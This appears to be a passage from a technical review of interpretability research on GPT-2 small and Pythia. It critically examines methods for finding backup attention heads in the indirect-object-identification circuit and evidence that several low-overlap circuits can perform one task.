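Under Ahmad and colleagues' law, a component can do almost nothing in the intact model and become important only after an ablation. Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation (CoAx) to find such components. The researcher supplies a set of primary components, and CoAx ranks every other component by how much more its ablation matters once the primary components are ablated.

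### The score

Let $R$ be the set of primaries to remove and $u$ a candidate backup. The method runs the model four times on each prompt: intact, without $u$, without $R$, and without both. Each run gives a vector $z$ with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The candidate's effect in the intact model, and its effect with the primaries already gone, are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\qquad \delta z_{u|R} = z_R - z_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

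In the earlier toy example, the effect of removing B is 0 while A is present and 2.7 once A is gone, an increase of 2.7.

GPT-2 small has about 50,000 logits, and Gong and colleagues reduce each vector of changes to a single number. They take the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, and average it over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

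Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities and gives a variance of zero. For small changes, half of $\mathcal{E}$ approximates the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. The score is the growth in this quantity:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|R}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Suppose the toy model has only two tokens and the correct one's logit is higher by 3, so their probabilities are 95.3% and 4.7%. A change of $d$ in the logit difference then has size $0.953 \times 0.047 \times d^2$. B's score is about $0.045 \times 2.7^2 - 0$, or 0.33.

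The subtraction treats the earlier toy components differently:

| Component | Effect in the intact model | Effect after its partner is gone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (irrelevant) | 0 | 0 | Zero |
| B (dormant backup of A) | 0 | 2.7 | Positive |
| T (parallel to S) | 0 | 3 | Positive |
| N (counterweight to P) | −2.1 | 0 | Negative |

A pure counterweight like N scores below zero, because its effect shrinks when it has nothing left to oppose. T scores as highly as a dormant backup even though it sends its signal all along, because the score measures whether a component becomes more important, not whether it becomes more active.

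### What the two propositions establish

The first proposition is the small theorem mentioned earlier, about backups that look irrelevant in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove it with an example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primaries are present and 0 once they are gone. Two candidates, $b$ and $n$, both have an activation of 1, and the model's support for the answer is

$$q + (1 - q)\,a_b$$

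where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$. With $q = 1$, the second term vanishes. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and neither does a slight change in its activation. The same holds for $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula. With $q = 0$, the support is simply $a_b$, so removing $b$ now loses all of it, while removing $n$ still changes nothing. No score built only from activation, sensitivity and separate ablation effect in the intact model can tell $b$ from $n$.

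For inputs of 0 and 1 the formula is an OR gate, and $b$ is active throughout, so the example resembles T more than B. The proposition also does not rule out using other evidence from the intact model, such as where a head attends or whether it fires together with the primaries. Both are informative on IOI.

The second proposition concerns interactions. The interaction of two components is their joint effect minus their separate effects. For A and B it is 3 − 0.3 − 0 = 2.7, the same as the growth in B's effect. For a larger set, the interaction is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate effects and the interactions of all smaller subsets. Writing $I$ for these terms,

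$$\delta z_{u|R} - \delta z_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq Q \subseteq R} I_{Q \cup \{u\}}$$

With three primaries, the sum has seven terms: the candidate's interaction with each primary, with each pair of primaries, and with all three. The equation holds because the candidate's effect after the removal equals the joint effect of $R$ and $u$ minus the effect of $R$ alone. When we expand these two effects into interactions, every term without $u$ appears in both and cancels.

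This identity is exact however nonlinear the model is. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) derives an equivalent decomposition for activation patching. In practice, CoAx obtains the whole sum without computing the individual terms. Scoring 141 candidates against three primaries takes 283 ablated runs per prompt, while measuring even the pairwise interactions alone would take 567. However, CoAx gives only the total, in which positive and negative interactions may cancel.

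### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. That leaves 141 candidate heads, including the eight that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, which is 0.5 by chance.

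| Ranking | Requires removing the primaries | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ablation effect | No | 0.603 |
| Best standard attribution score (gradient-based) | No | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect with the primaries gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Yes | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Yes | 0.984 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | Yes | 0.971 |
| Firing together with the primaries | No | 0.93 |
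| Attention to the indirect object | No | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement over separate ablation comes from comparing a head's effect with and without the name movers. The effect without them is a poor guide by itself, because many heads matter either way. Still, an AUC of 0.941 means that about eight of the 133 unlabelled heads rank above a typical backup. Only four of the labelled backups are in the top eight, and about six are in the top twenty.

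This is partly because the score measures the change in a head's squared effect. A head whose effect grows from 1 to 1.1 gains 0.21, while one that goes from 0 to 0.4 gains only 0.16. CoAx therefore favours heads that already matter. Ablating one of its top eight in the intact model removes 0.112 of the logit difference on average, against 0.046 for a labelled backup. Once the primaries are gone, the averages are 0.136 and 0.102, so by this measure the labelled backups' effects grow much more. The ratio corrects for a head's starting importance and places all eight backups in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues keep the difference as their default because it fits the second proposition and avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.

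The best control tests whether any similar damage would expose the same heads. It uses the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, in harm to the task and in how far they moved the model's output. With each of these as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40 on new prompts, so the ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes. The AUC is still 0.909 among heads in the last three layers, so the ranking does not simply favour late layers, where all the backups are.

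The two rankings at the bottom of the table need no ablation. This doesn't contradict the first proposition, but it weakens the practical case for CoAx on this circuit. The attention ranking requires knowing what a name mover does. The ranking by firing together needs only the primary set, as CoAx does, but it can mislead. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that fired together and then ablated the most promising group. In two ordinary models, this damaged predictions more than ablating random heads did, but it improved predictions in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks.

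### Are the eight labels right?

These figures measure agreement with labels that Wang and colleagues assigned using an arbitrary cut-off. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a reason to doubt some of those labels. They replaced heads' outputs with those from prompts containing different names, and compared each backup's effect on the logit difference with and without the name movers. The effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by at most 0.02 without the name movers. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of heads 10.6 and 11.9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2 went from reducing the logit difference by 0.36 to increasing it by 0.24.

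If this is right, a perfect measure of growing importance would rank three of the eight labelled heads low and get a lower score as a result. But this finding comes from a different ablation method and is based only on the logit difference, while CoAx covers the whole vocabulary.

Apart from the ratio, the highest-scoring ranking is by change in direct contribution, which closely resembles the measurement that produced the labels. Its top eight heads repeatedly include 10.7, the negative name mover, whose opposition weakens when the name movers are ablated.

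Gong and colleagues also built a second set of labels without removing any primaries. They selected heads that attend to the indirect object and whose weights copy names, then labelled the weak contributors among them as likely backups. The resulting five heads were three of the original eight, plus 11.1 and 11.6. CoAx separated these from the other heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for separate ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also treat 11.6 as a backup, so the original list probably omits at least one backup.

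### Joint damage and the 5% figure

The gap between separate and joint ablation is clearest for whole groups of heads. The intact logit difference here is 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate losses. The damage from removing the eight backups is 0.30 in the intact model but 1.02 once the name movers are gone. The backups are not dormant as a group, since removing them from the intact model does slightly more damage than removing the name movers. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger discrepancy in transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks, where removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times the damage expected from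 the individual results.

The loss of 0.28 is about 11% of 2.57, while Wang and colleagues reported a 5% drop for the same three heads. Their intact logit difference was 3.56, so the drop was about 0.18. The experiments differ in two main ways. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps the information that a head is outputting some name, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which removes that information too. Wang and colleagues also used 15 sentence templates with the names in both orders, while Gong and colleagues used 96 versions of a single template.

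Either difference could explain the gap, and neither paper separates their effects. The prompts also affect the result. In another of Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the same heads lowered the logit difference from 2.58 to 2.36, or about 9%. The percentages therefore depend too much on the set-up to measure how much redundancy GPT-2 small has.

### Freezing the response

A head can rank highly without doing any of the repair, so Gong and colleagues applied the freezing test described earlier to groups of eight heads. They removed the name movers, held each group at its original outputs, and measured any further fall in the logit difference. In the toy example, removing A leaves an output of 2.7, and freezing B at its original value of 0 reduces it to 0.

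| Heads frozen | Labelled backups among them | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| The eight labelled backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by CoAx | 4 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by effect with the primaries gone | 1 | 0.03 |
| Eight random heads | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |
| Top eight by firing together | 3 | 1.97 |
| Top eight by the best standard attribution score | 0 | 1.36 |

This is good evidence that the CoAx heads' response mediates repair. The comparison with random heads is weaker than it looks, because their loss varied widely (standard deviation 0.37).

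The last two rows show that a larger loss doesn't identify a better set of backups. Freezing also prevents a head that opposes the answer from reducing its opposition. If P is removed and N stays frozen at −2.1, the output falls from 0 to −2.1, even though N never supported the answer. The group in the last row contains no labelled backups, and only heads in the last two layers can respond to the removal, so the negative name movers are plausible sources of its loss.

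Two of the labelled backups, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to the removal either. Ahmad and colleagues excluded them from their own test because they share a layer with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name mover is in a later layer. Their outputs are the same before and after the removal, so freezing them has no effect. If they become more important, it is because later components use their output differently.

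The heads' direct contributions also suggest that the eight backups account for only about half of the compensation, although Gong and colleagues credit all of it to them. Ablating the name movers raised the backups' combined contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. The increase in the other heads fits the earlier finding that the negative heads account for a large share of self-repair on IOI.

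The backups' response is also gradual. As the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose by about 4% of its original value with each step. This agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' view that later heads respond to the name movers all along.

### Completing the circuit

If CoAx finds the missing backups, adding them to a circuit should make the circuit react to damage as the model does. Gong and colleagues measured how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the full model when the name movers are removed. They defined the circuit's incompleteness as the gap between the two falls. In the toy example, removing A causes a fall of 0.3 in the model and 3 in the circuit {A}, a gap of 2.7. Adding B to the circuit closes the gap.

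The IOI circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the top eight CoAx heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The CoAx heads did slightly better than the labelled backups, which gave 0.30. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though only one of them is a labelled backup and freezing them barely matters. A circuit can evidently match the size of the model's fall without reproducing the mechanism behind it.

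This test is also much weaker than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which covers every subset of the circuit. Gong and colleagues tested the removal of only one set, the same one they had used to choose the additional heads. Wang and colleagues' greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09 in a circuit that already included the backups.

Gong and colleagues then compared removing the name movers and the CoAx heads with removing the name movers and the labelled backups. On a typical prompt, the logit differences were 0.99 apart. With random heads in place of the CoAx heads, the gap was 1.24. They call the CoAx match close, but it is only modestly better than chance on this measure. The match is better on the full output distribution, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for the CoAx heads and 0.47 for random heads.

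### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has an established list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used the freezing test as a substitute. They ran the 12 tests mentioned earlier, one for each combination of four primary sets and three prompt forms. The correlation between a head's CoAx score and its repair was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. A score this weakly related to repair could help researchers choose which heads to test first, but it can't replace the freezing test.

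They also applied CoAx to eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to continue a random sequence of tokens on its second appearance, and the primary set was the four strongest induction heads. In every model, removing these along with the top ten CoAx heads did more damage than removing them with ten random heads, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5.

Beating random heads is a weak test here, because many heads outside the primary set help with repetition. Removing the heads CoAx chose did more damage than removing each model's next ten induction heads in five of the eight models. Ablating heads separately in the intact model identified more damaging heads than CoAx in three of the eight. Averaged over model families, one gradient-based score from the intact model did about as well as CoAx (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70 for CoAx). The experiment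 shows that CoAx finds heads that matter in other models, but it doesn't establish that they are backups, because it measures total damage rather than how much each head's importance grew.

### Choosing what to remove

Researchers must identify the primary components before they can run CoAx. An incomplete set can work as well as a complete one. On IOI, the AUC was 0.94 with one name mover, 0.97 with two and 0.94 with all three. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who is unsure about a head should probably leave it out.

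A harder problem is that a backup may have its own backup, which hides it just as B hides A. Suppose the toy model has a third component, Z, which writes 2.5 only when both A and B are gone. With A removed, B still supplies the answer, so removing Z doesn't change the output and Z's score is zero. B's score also falls, because removing B after A now lowers the output by only 0.2, from 2.7 to 2.5, instead of by 2.7.

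GPT-2 small may contain further layers of this kind. With all three name movers and all eight backups removed, it still has a logit difference of about 1.27, half of the original. Some of that may come from weaker opposition by the negative heads or from the MLP layers, and some from backups that no one has labelled. One could search for these by adding the heads that CoAx finds to the removed set and running CoAx again, reusing the measurements from the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe this option but report results from only a single round.

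## Low-overlap circuits for one task in GPT-2

Gong and colleagues start from a known circuit and look for the parts that would replace it. The known circuit may also be only one of many, and another search might have found a different one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They found two circuits in GPT-2 small that both perform IOI perfectly but share only about 4% of their edges. Earlier work on whether explanations are unique used toy networks small enough to enumerate every circuit, whereas GPT-2 small is a pretrained language model.

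Low-overlap circuits for the same task challenge the assumption that each of a model's abilities comes from one mechanism, or nearly one. Few researchers state this assumption outright, but some benchmarks score a search method by how closely it recovers a single reference circuit, and others reward the smallest circuit that still works. Both kinds of scoring make most sense if each task has one correct circuit.

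### Circuits that have to work alone

The graph in these experiments has about 32,500 edges, which connect the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Each head has separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. Cutting an edge stops one component from receiving another's output but leaves that output available to the other components.

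Many tests of a circuit replace the values on cut edges with averages or with values from another prompt. Chen and colleagues set them to zero instead, so the circuit has to do the task without any contribution from the rest of the model. They call such a circuit a "sheaf". The term comes from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which removes individual weights as well as edges.

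Yu and colleagues chose zero as the replacement activation because the usual replacements may carry information about the task. On IOI, the cosine similarity between original and replacement activations was 0.94 for averages and 0.996 for values from an altered prompt. These similarities aren't conclusive evidence, since much of a component's output may be the same on every prompt and contain no information about the answer.

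Zero ablation has the drawbacks described earlier, and here it zeroes about 96% of the edges at once, which puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. A search that succeeds under these conditions may have found a computation that the model normally performs, or a set of edges that happens to give the right answer when all the others are zeroed.

### A penalty for reusing edges

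The search learns one number $l_e$ for each edge $e$ and leaves the model's weights alone. A higher $l_e$ makes the edge more likely to stay. At each training step the search adds random noise and switches every edge fully on or off, but it computes gradients as if the switches were continuous. It minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

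where the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. Let $p_C$ be the probabilities that the circuit assigns and $p_{\bar C}$ those of its complement, which is the model without the circuit's edges. For prompts $x_i$, the model's own answers $\hat y_i$ and $K$ candidate answers $y_k$, the terms are

$$L_{\text{fidelity}} = -\sum_i \log p_C(\hat y_i \mid x_i)$$

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e)$$

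$$L_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log p_{\bar C}(y_k \mid x_i)$$

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set of edges that earlier circuits already use, and $\sigma$ maps $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1. The fidelity term trains the circuit to match the model's answers, and the sparsity term penalizes every edge. The completeness term is lowest when the complement (the rest of the model) gives all the candidate answers equal probability, so minimizing it pushes the complement to fail at the task.

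The first three terms come from Yu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which penalizes using edges in $R$. The search can still reuse an edge if that improves the other terms enough to outweigh the penalty.

They kept only prompts that the full model gets right. They counted a prompt as correct if the circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. This scoring is looser than Wang and colleagues' faithfulness metric, which compares logit differences. A circuit that preferred the right name by 0.1 logits on every prompt would score 100%, even though the full model's preference averages 3.56 logits.

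### Two circuits for IOI

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the graph | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, an overlap of 4.1%. Most of the shared edges are in the early layers.

Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for other tasks. Most of these tasks concern grammar, such as completing "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself". One is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%, and overlap ranged from 5.1% on a grammar task to 11.0% on the Python task.

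The circuits overlap much more in components than in edges. A uses 68% of the model's components and B uses 73%, with an overlap of 64%. Two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. On the Python task, the two circuits share 93% of their components. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how their components are connected, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation like Wang and colleagues', which assigns roles to heads, could in principle fit two circuits that share hardly any edges.

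### How much overlap to expect by chance

Chen and colleagues call the 4.1% overlap close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about

$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}500} \approx 46$$

edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The observed 96 is about twice that. Random draws would typically miss 46 by only six or seven edges, so the excess isn't luck, although it is small next to the size of the circuits. Some of it may arise because every working circuit has to connect the input to the output, which a random set of edges need not do.

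Without the penalty, the search selects the same edges far more often. Two runs that differed only in their random seeds gave IOI circuits of 897 and 971 edges. They shared 292 edges, compared with 27 expected by chance, which is 18.5% of all the edges in either circuit. The search therefore tends to select certain edges, but the runs with the penalty show that it can find circuits without most of them.

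Even 18.5% may have little to do with IOI. Without the penalty, Chen and colleagues report overlaps of 20–26% between two circuits for the same grammar task. This is only slightly more than the 15–21% that Yu and colleagues found between circuits for different grammar tasks. The choice of search method can affect overlap more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani found that two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% in their components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A small overlap between two circuits may therefore reflect the searches as much as the model.

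### Twenty runs

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. These are the IOI results:

| | Different random seeds only | With the overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Ratio of the last two | 0.30% | 0.15% |

They take the shrinking ratio of intersection to union as a sign that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But adding a run can never enlarge the intersection or reduce the union, so the ratio would fall anyway unless the circuits were identical. If every run independently kept each important edge with a probability of 90%, only about 12% of those edges would appear in all 20 circuits, because $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

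The circuits overlap more than chance would predict, despite the low ratio. If each were a random 3% of the graph, the expected number of edges in all 20 would be effectively zero, so chance doesn't explain the 11 observed. Twenty random circuits of the penalized size would also cover about 14,300 distinct edges, nearly twice the 7,382 observed. Even when reuse is penalized, the runs draw on a limited part of the model.

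The pair's 4.1% overlap also seems to be near the lowest the penalty can achieve. In the penalized series of 20 circuits, the first two shared 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9%.

On the other tasks, between 9 and 37 edges appeared in all 20 penalized circuits, and the least accurate circuit scored 82%. Pythia-160M showed the same general pattern, but its circuits were weaker. On IOI, they averaged 2,215 edges and 80% accuracy, and 39 edges appeared in all of them.

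### Three other search methods

The variation also appears with ACDC, an older automated method that works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. Chen and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer. The resulting circuits differed, even though heads in the same layer run in parallel and so have no natural order.

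Redundancy would produce this. In the earlier example, S and T each send a signal to G, and one signal is enough. If ACDC visits S first, it removes S because doing so changes nothing, then keeps T because T is now essential. If it visits T first, it removes T and keeps S. ACDC reports a single circuit each time, and a reader can't tell from either result that the other was possible.

Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, much like the search above, but fills cut edges with values from altered prompts. Chen and colleagues trained it on IOI with two objectives. One depends only on the task's answer. The other, the method's original objective, measures how closely the circuit matches the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

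| Method | Edges in all runs | Edges in any run | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, values from altered prompts | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, answer only | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, whole vocabulary | 226 | 787 | 499 | 97.0% |

When the circuit had to match the whole vocabulary, 45% of an average circuit appeared in every run, compared with 11% when only the answer counted. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% instead of 6%. The Python task showed a similar contrast (34% and 11%). Larger circuits share more edges by chance, but random circuits of 499 edges would overlap by less than 1%.

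Chen and colleagues regard this stability as only apparent. They think matching the whole vocabulary forces the circuit to keep edges that shape the output generally and have nothing to do with the task. That may be right, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that many circuits can satisfy a yes-or-no criterion and a stricter criterion excludes most of them. Part of the non-uniqueness would then come from using a loose criterion. Some remains even under the stricter objective, since an overlap of 34% means that most of the edges still differ.

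The evidence from edge attribution patching (EAP) is weaker. EAP uses gradients to estimate every edge's effect at once and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Its IOI circuits changed when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts. But these circuits perform the task too poorly to count as competing explanations of it. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, an EAP circuit with about 3.5% of the edges scored 58% on IOI, not far above guessing.

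### A core of three edges

The few edges common to all the circuits account for most of the accuracy. Chen and colleagues intersected the IOI circuits they had found, kept only the edges on a path from input to output, and ran the result. It had just 11 edges but still scored over 90%. The 900 or so other edges in a typical circuit, which vary between runs, therefore add less than 10 points of accuracy. An overlap score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all edges equally.

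They then tried every subset of the 11 edges and found a chain of three that scores 86.7% by itself:

1. from the input to the first MLP layer,
2. from that layer to the values of head 10.7,
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

It is surprising that a circuit built on head 10.7 can favour "Mary", because in the full model this head is the negative name mover that attends to "Mary" and lowers the name's score. Chen and colleagues do not explain this, but the list of edges suggests a possible reason.

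No edge leads to the head's queries or keys. With both inputs at zero, the head cannot distinguish positions, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It then lowers the score of each token in the sentence in proportion to how often that token occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more.

Let $n$ be the number of tokens in the prompt and $s_w$ the amount by which the head would lower the score of a name $w$ if it attended only to that name. Ignoring the other words and any effect of one name on the other,

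$$\text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}} \approx \frac{2s_{\text{John}} - s_{\text{Mary}}}{n}$$

The IOI sentence has 14 tokens. If $s$ were 14 for both names, "John" would lose 2 and "Mary" would lose 1, so the circuit would prefer "Mary" by 1. The circuit would choose the wrong name only when the head suppresses the right name more than twice as strongly as the wrong one. This could explain at least some of the 13% of prompts it gets wrong.

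The weight analysis in *Copy Suppression* followed the same path and supports this interpretation. For 98.9% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head reads the token, that token is among the 5% whose scores the head lowers most.

If the inference is right, the three edges pick the less frequent name by crude counting, which is not how the full model does it. Head 10.7 has opposite effects in the circuit and in the full model, so the circuit's 86.7% accuracy is not evidence that it explains how the model finds the answer.

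A simple test would be to repeat "Mary" as well. With each name mentioned twice, the three-edge circuit's accuracy should drop to about chance. Wang and colleagues found that the full model still chose correctly on about three in four such prompts.

### Whether the model can do without the core

At first the three edges look indispensable. Chen and colleagues removed them from the IOI circuits they had already found, and average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the edges from the search, it no longer found any circuit above 80%. The low-overlap circuits all fail without this short chain, so they are not independent of one another.

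Chen and colleagues reply that the core is needed only because IOI mixes prompts whose answer is the first name in the sentence with prompts whose answer is the second. They banned the three edges, searched for a circuit for each kind of prompt separately, and again found sparse circuits that performed well.

But splitting the prompts this way changes the task. If the answer is always the second name, a circuit can copy that name without checking which name is repeated. The original mixture of prompts rules out this shortcut. Circuits that avoid the core on half of the prompts therefore don't show that anything can replace it on IOI as a whole. Running each circuit on the other half would help show whether it uses the shortcut, since a circuit that relies on position should choose the wrong name there.

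Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable, which is correct for the full model. When the three-edge circuit runs alone, every edge is essential, because removing any one breaks the chain. But removing any two of them damages the full model, so the table is also an example of damage that removing parts one at a time would miss.

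The result for pairs is hard to explain. Removing any one edge already breaks the chain, so removing a second must lower accuracy through another path. For instance, head 10.7 can still influence the last layer after it loses its edge to the output. An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance. The damaged model ranks the wrong name higher on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so it still distinguishes the names and has not merely lost information.

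### Why the complements fail

Removing circuit A from the model leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place. B scores 100% when run alone, yet the model without A scores 46.2%. The result of removing B is equally odd, since 92% of A remains.

In the OR model described earlier, removing one circuit leaves the other to give the right answer. A and B evidently don't behave like that, for at least two possible reasons.

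One possibility is that the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, so removing A also breaks B. The results for the three-edge core make this likely. Running B without the 96 edges would test it directly.

The other is interference. The complement of A contains most of B but also about 30,000 further edges, and B may work only when those edges are inactive. Modest additions seem to do little harm. When Yu and colleagues merged pairs of circuits for different grammar tasks, the merged circuits still scored 80–100%. But merging adds only some hundreds of edges to a circuit, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of adding 30,000.

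The complements fail partly because the search optimizes for their failure. Chen and colleagues use the complements' low accuracy as evidence that the circuits are complete, but the completeness term rewards choosing edges whose removal does damage, and those edges need not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing its own. When they used one search method to select heads and MLP layers, the difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, so the problem may be that heads and layers are too coarse.

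This meaning of "complete" is also weaker than Wang and colleagues', because checking that the complement fails covers only the case where the whole circuit is removed.

### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues propose that models in general contain several low-overlap circuits for each task, and they try to prove it by counting. Different sets of numbers can have the same sum. For example, {1, 6} and {3, 4} share no numbers, but both add up to 7. Similarly, if each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, two circuits with different edges can produce the same output.

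Suppose a dataset has $N$ prompts and the task depends on $m$ logits per prompt. A circuit's effect is then a list of $D = N \times m$ numbers, which is the sum of its edges' contributions. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any of these numbers, a circuit of $s$ edges can move each one by at most $sB$ in either direction. Dividing that range into steps of size $\delta$ gives at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

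cells. A graph with $|E|$ edges contains $\binom{|E|}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. If that is more than $K$, two of them must fall into the same cell, and their outputs differ by at most $\delta$. To guarantee a pair with little overlap, the average cell must hold more circuits than the number that overlap heavily with any given one.

Finally, a circuit gives the same top answer as the model if each of its logits differs from the model's by less than half the model's winning margin. For example, if the margin is 3 and no logit shifts by more than 1.4, the winner still leads by at least 0.2.

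The counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, possibly on wrong answers. Both can be faithful only if their outputs are also close to the full model's, which the proof assumes. The theorem also assumes that a matching pair with low overlap exists, and the counting argument gives conditions under which one would.

Those conditions are also very hard to meet. With 1,000 IOI prompts and the logits of the two names, $D$ is 2,000. Even if $\delta$ is as large as the biggest contribution of any edge, there are about $10^{6730}$ cells for circuits of 1,158 edges, but only about $10^{2169}$ such circuits. The counting argument therefore doesn't guarantee a matching pair on a dataset of that size, though one may still exist, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

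Another problem is that the theorem assumes fixed contributions. This may hold for small changes to the model, but these circuits omit 96% of the edges. The assumption also rules out backup components, because a backup's contribution depends on whether the primary component is present. If redundancy in GPT-2 small often takes that form, the theorem does not describe GPT-2 small.

### The contrast with backup heads

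Chen and colleagues argue that their low-overlap circuits differ from backup heads and the hydra effect because the circuits are all active in normal operation, whereas backups are not. If so, redundancy would be an ordinary feature of the model rather than a response to damage.

Their experiments can't establish this, because they test each circuit by removing everything else, a far larger ablation than removing three name movers. In the earlier toy example, component B writes nothing in the intact model but scores 90% when it runs alone. A circuit made of such dormant components could pass the same test. The three-edge circuit shows the problem more clearly, because head 10.7 is active in the intact model but lowers the correct answer's logit there.

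The difference from backup heads may also be smaller than they suggest, since several of the backups on IOI are already partly active in the intact model. One could test whether circuits A and B both help in normal operation by separately weakening the edges unique to each by a few percent, leaving the rest of the model intact, and checking whether the logit difference falls in both cases.

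## Seventy-five copying circuits from Pythia models

Chen and colleagues penalized reusing edges, so their search favored circuits with low overlap. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used no such penalty and still got a different circuit from every extraction. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they conclude that the circuits are interchangeable versions of a single computation. Jingcheng Niu also helped develop the sheaf method that Chen and colleagues extended.

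### One task with rarer and commoner words

The task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. Transformers typically do this with the previous-token and induction heads described earlier, and here the induction heads copy the word they attend to. The meaning of the words doesn't matter, so the researchers could change the words without changing the task.

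The researchers varied how often the words occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each of the four frequency bands contained 703 words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to the words' natural frequency. For each condition, they generated three sets of prompts and ran ACDC, the pruning method described earlier, on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

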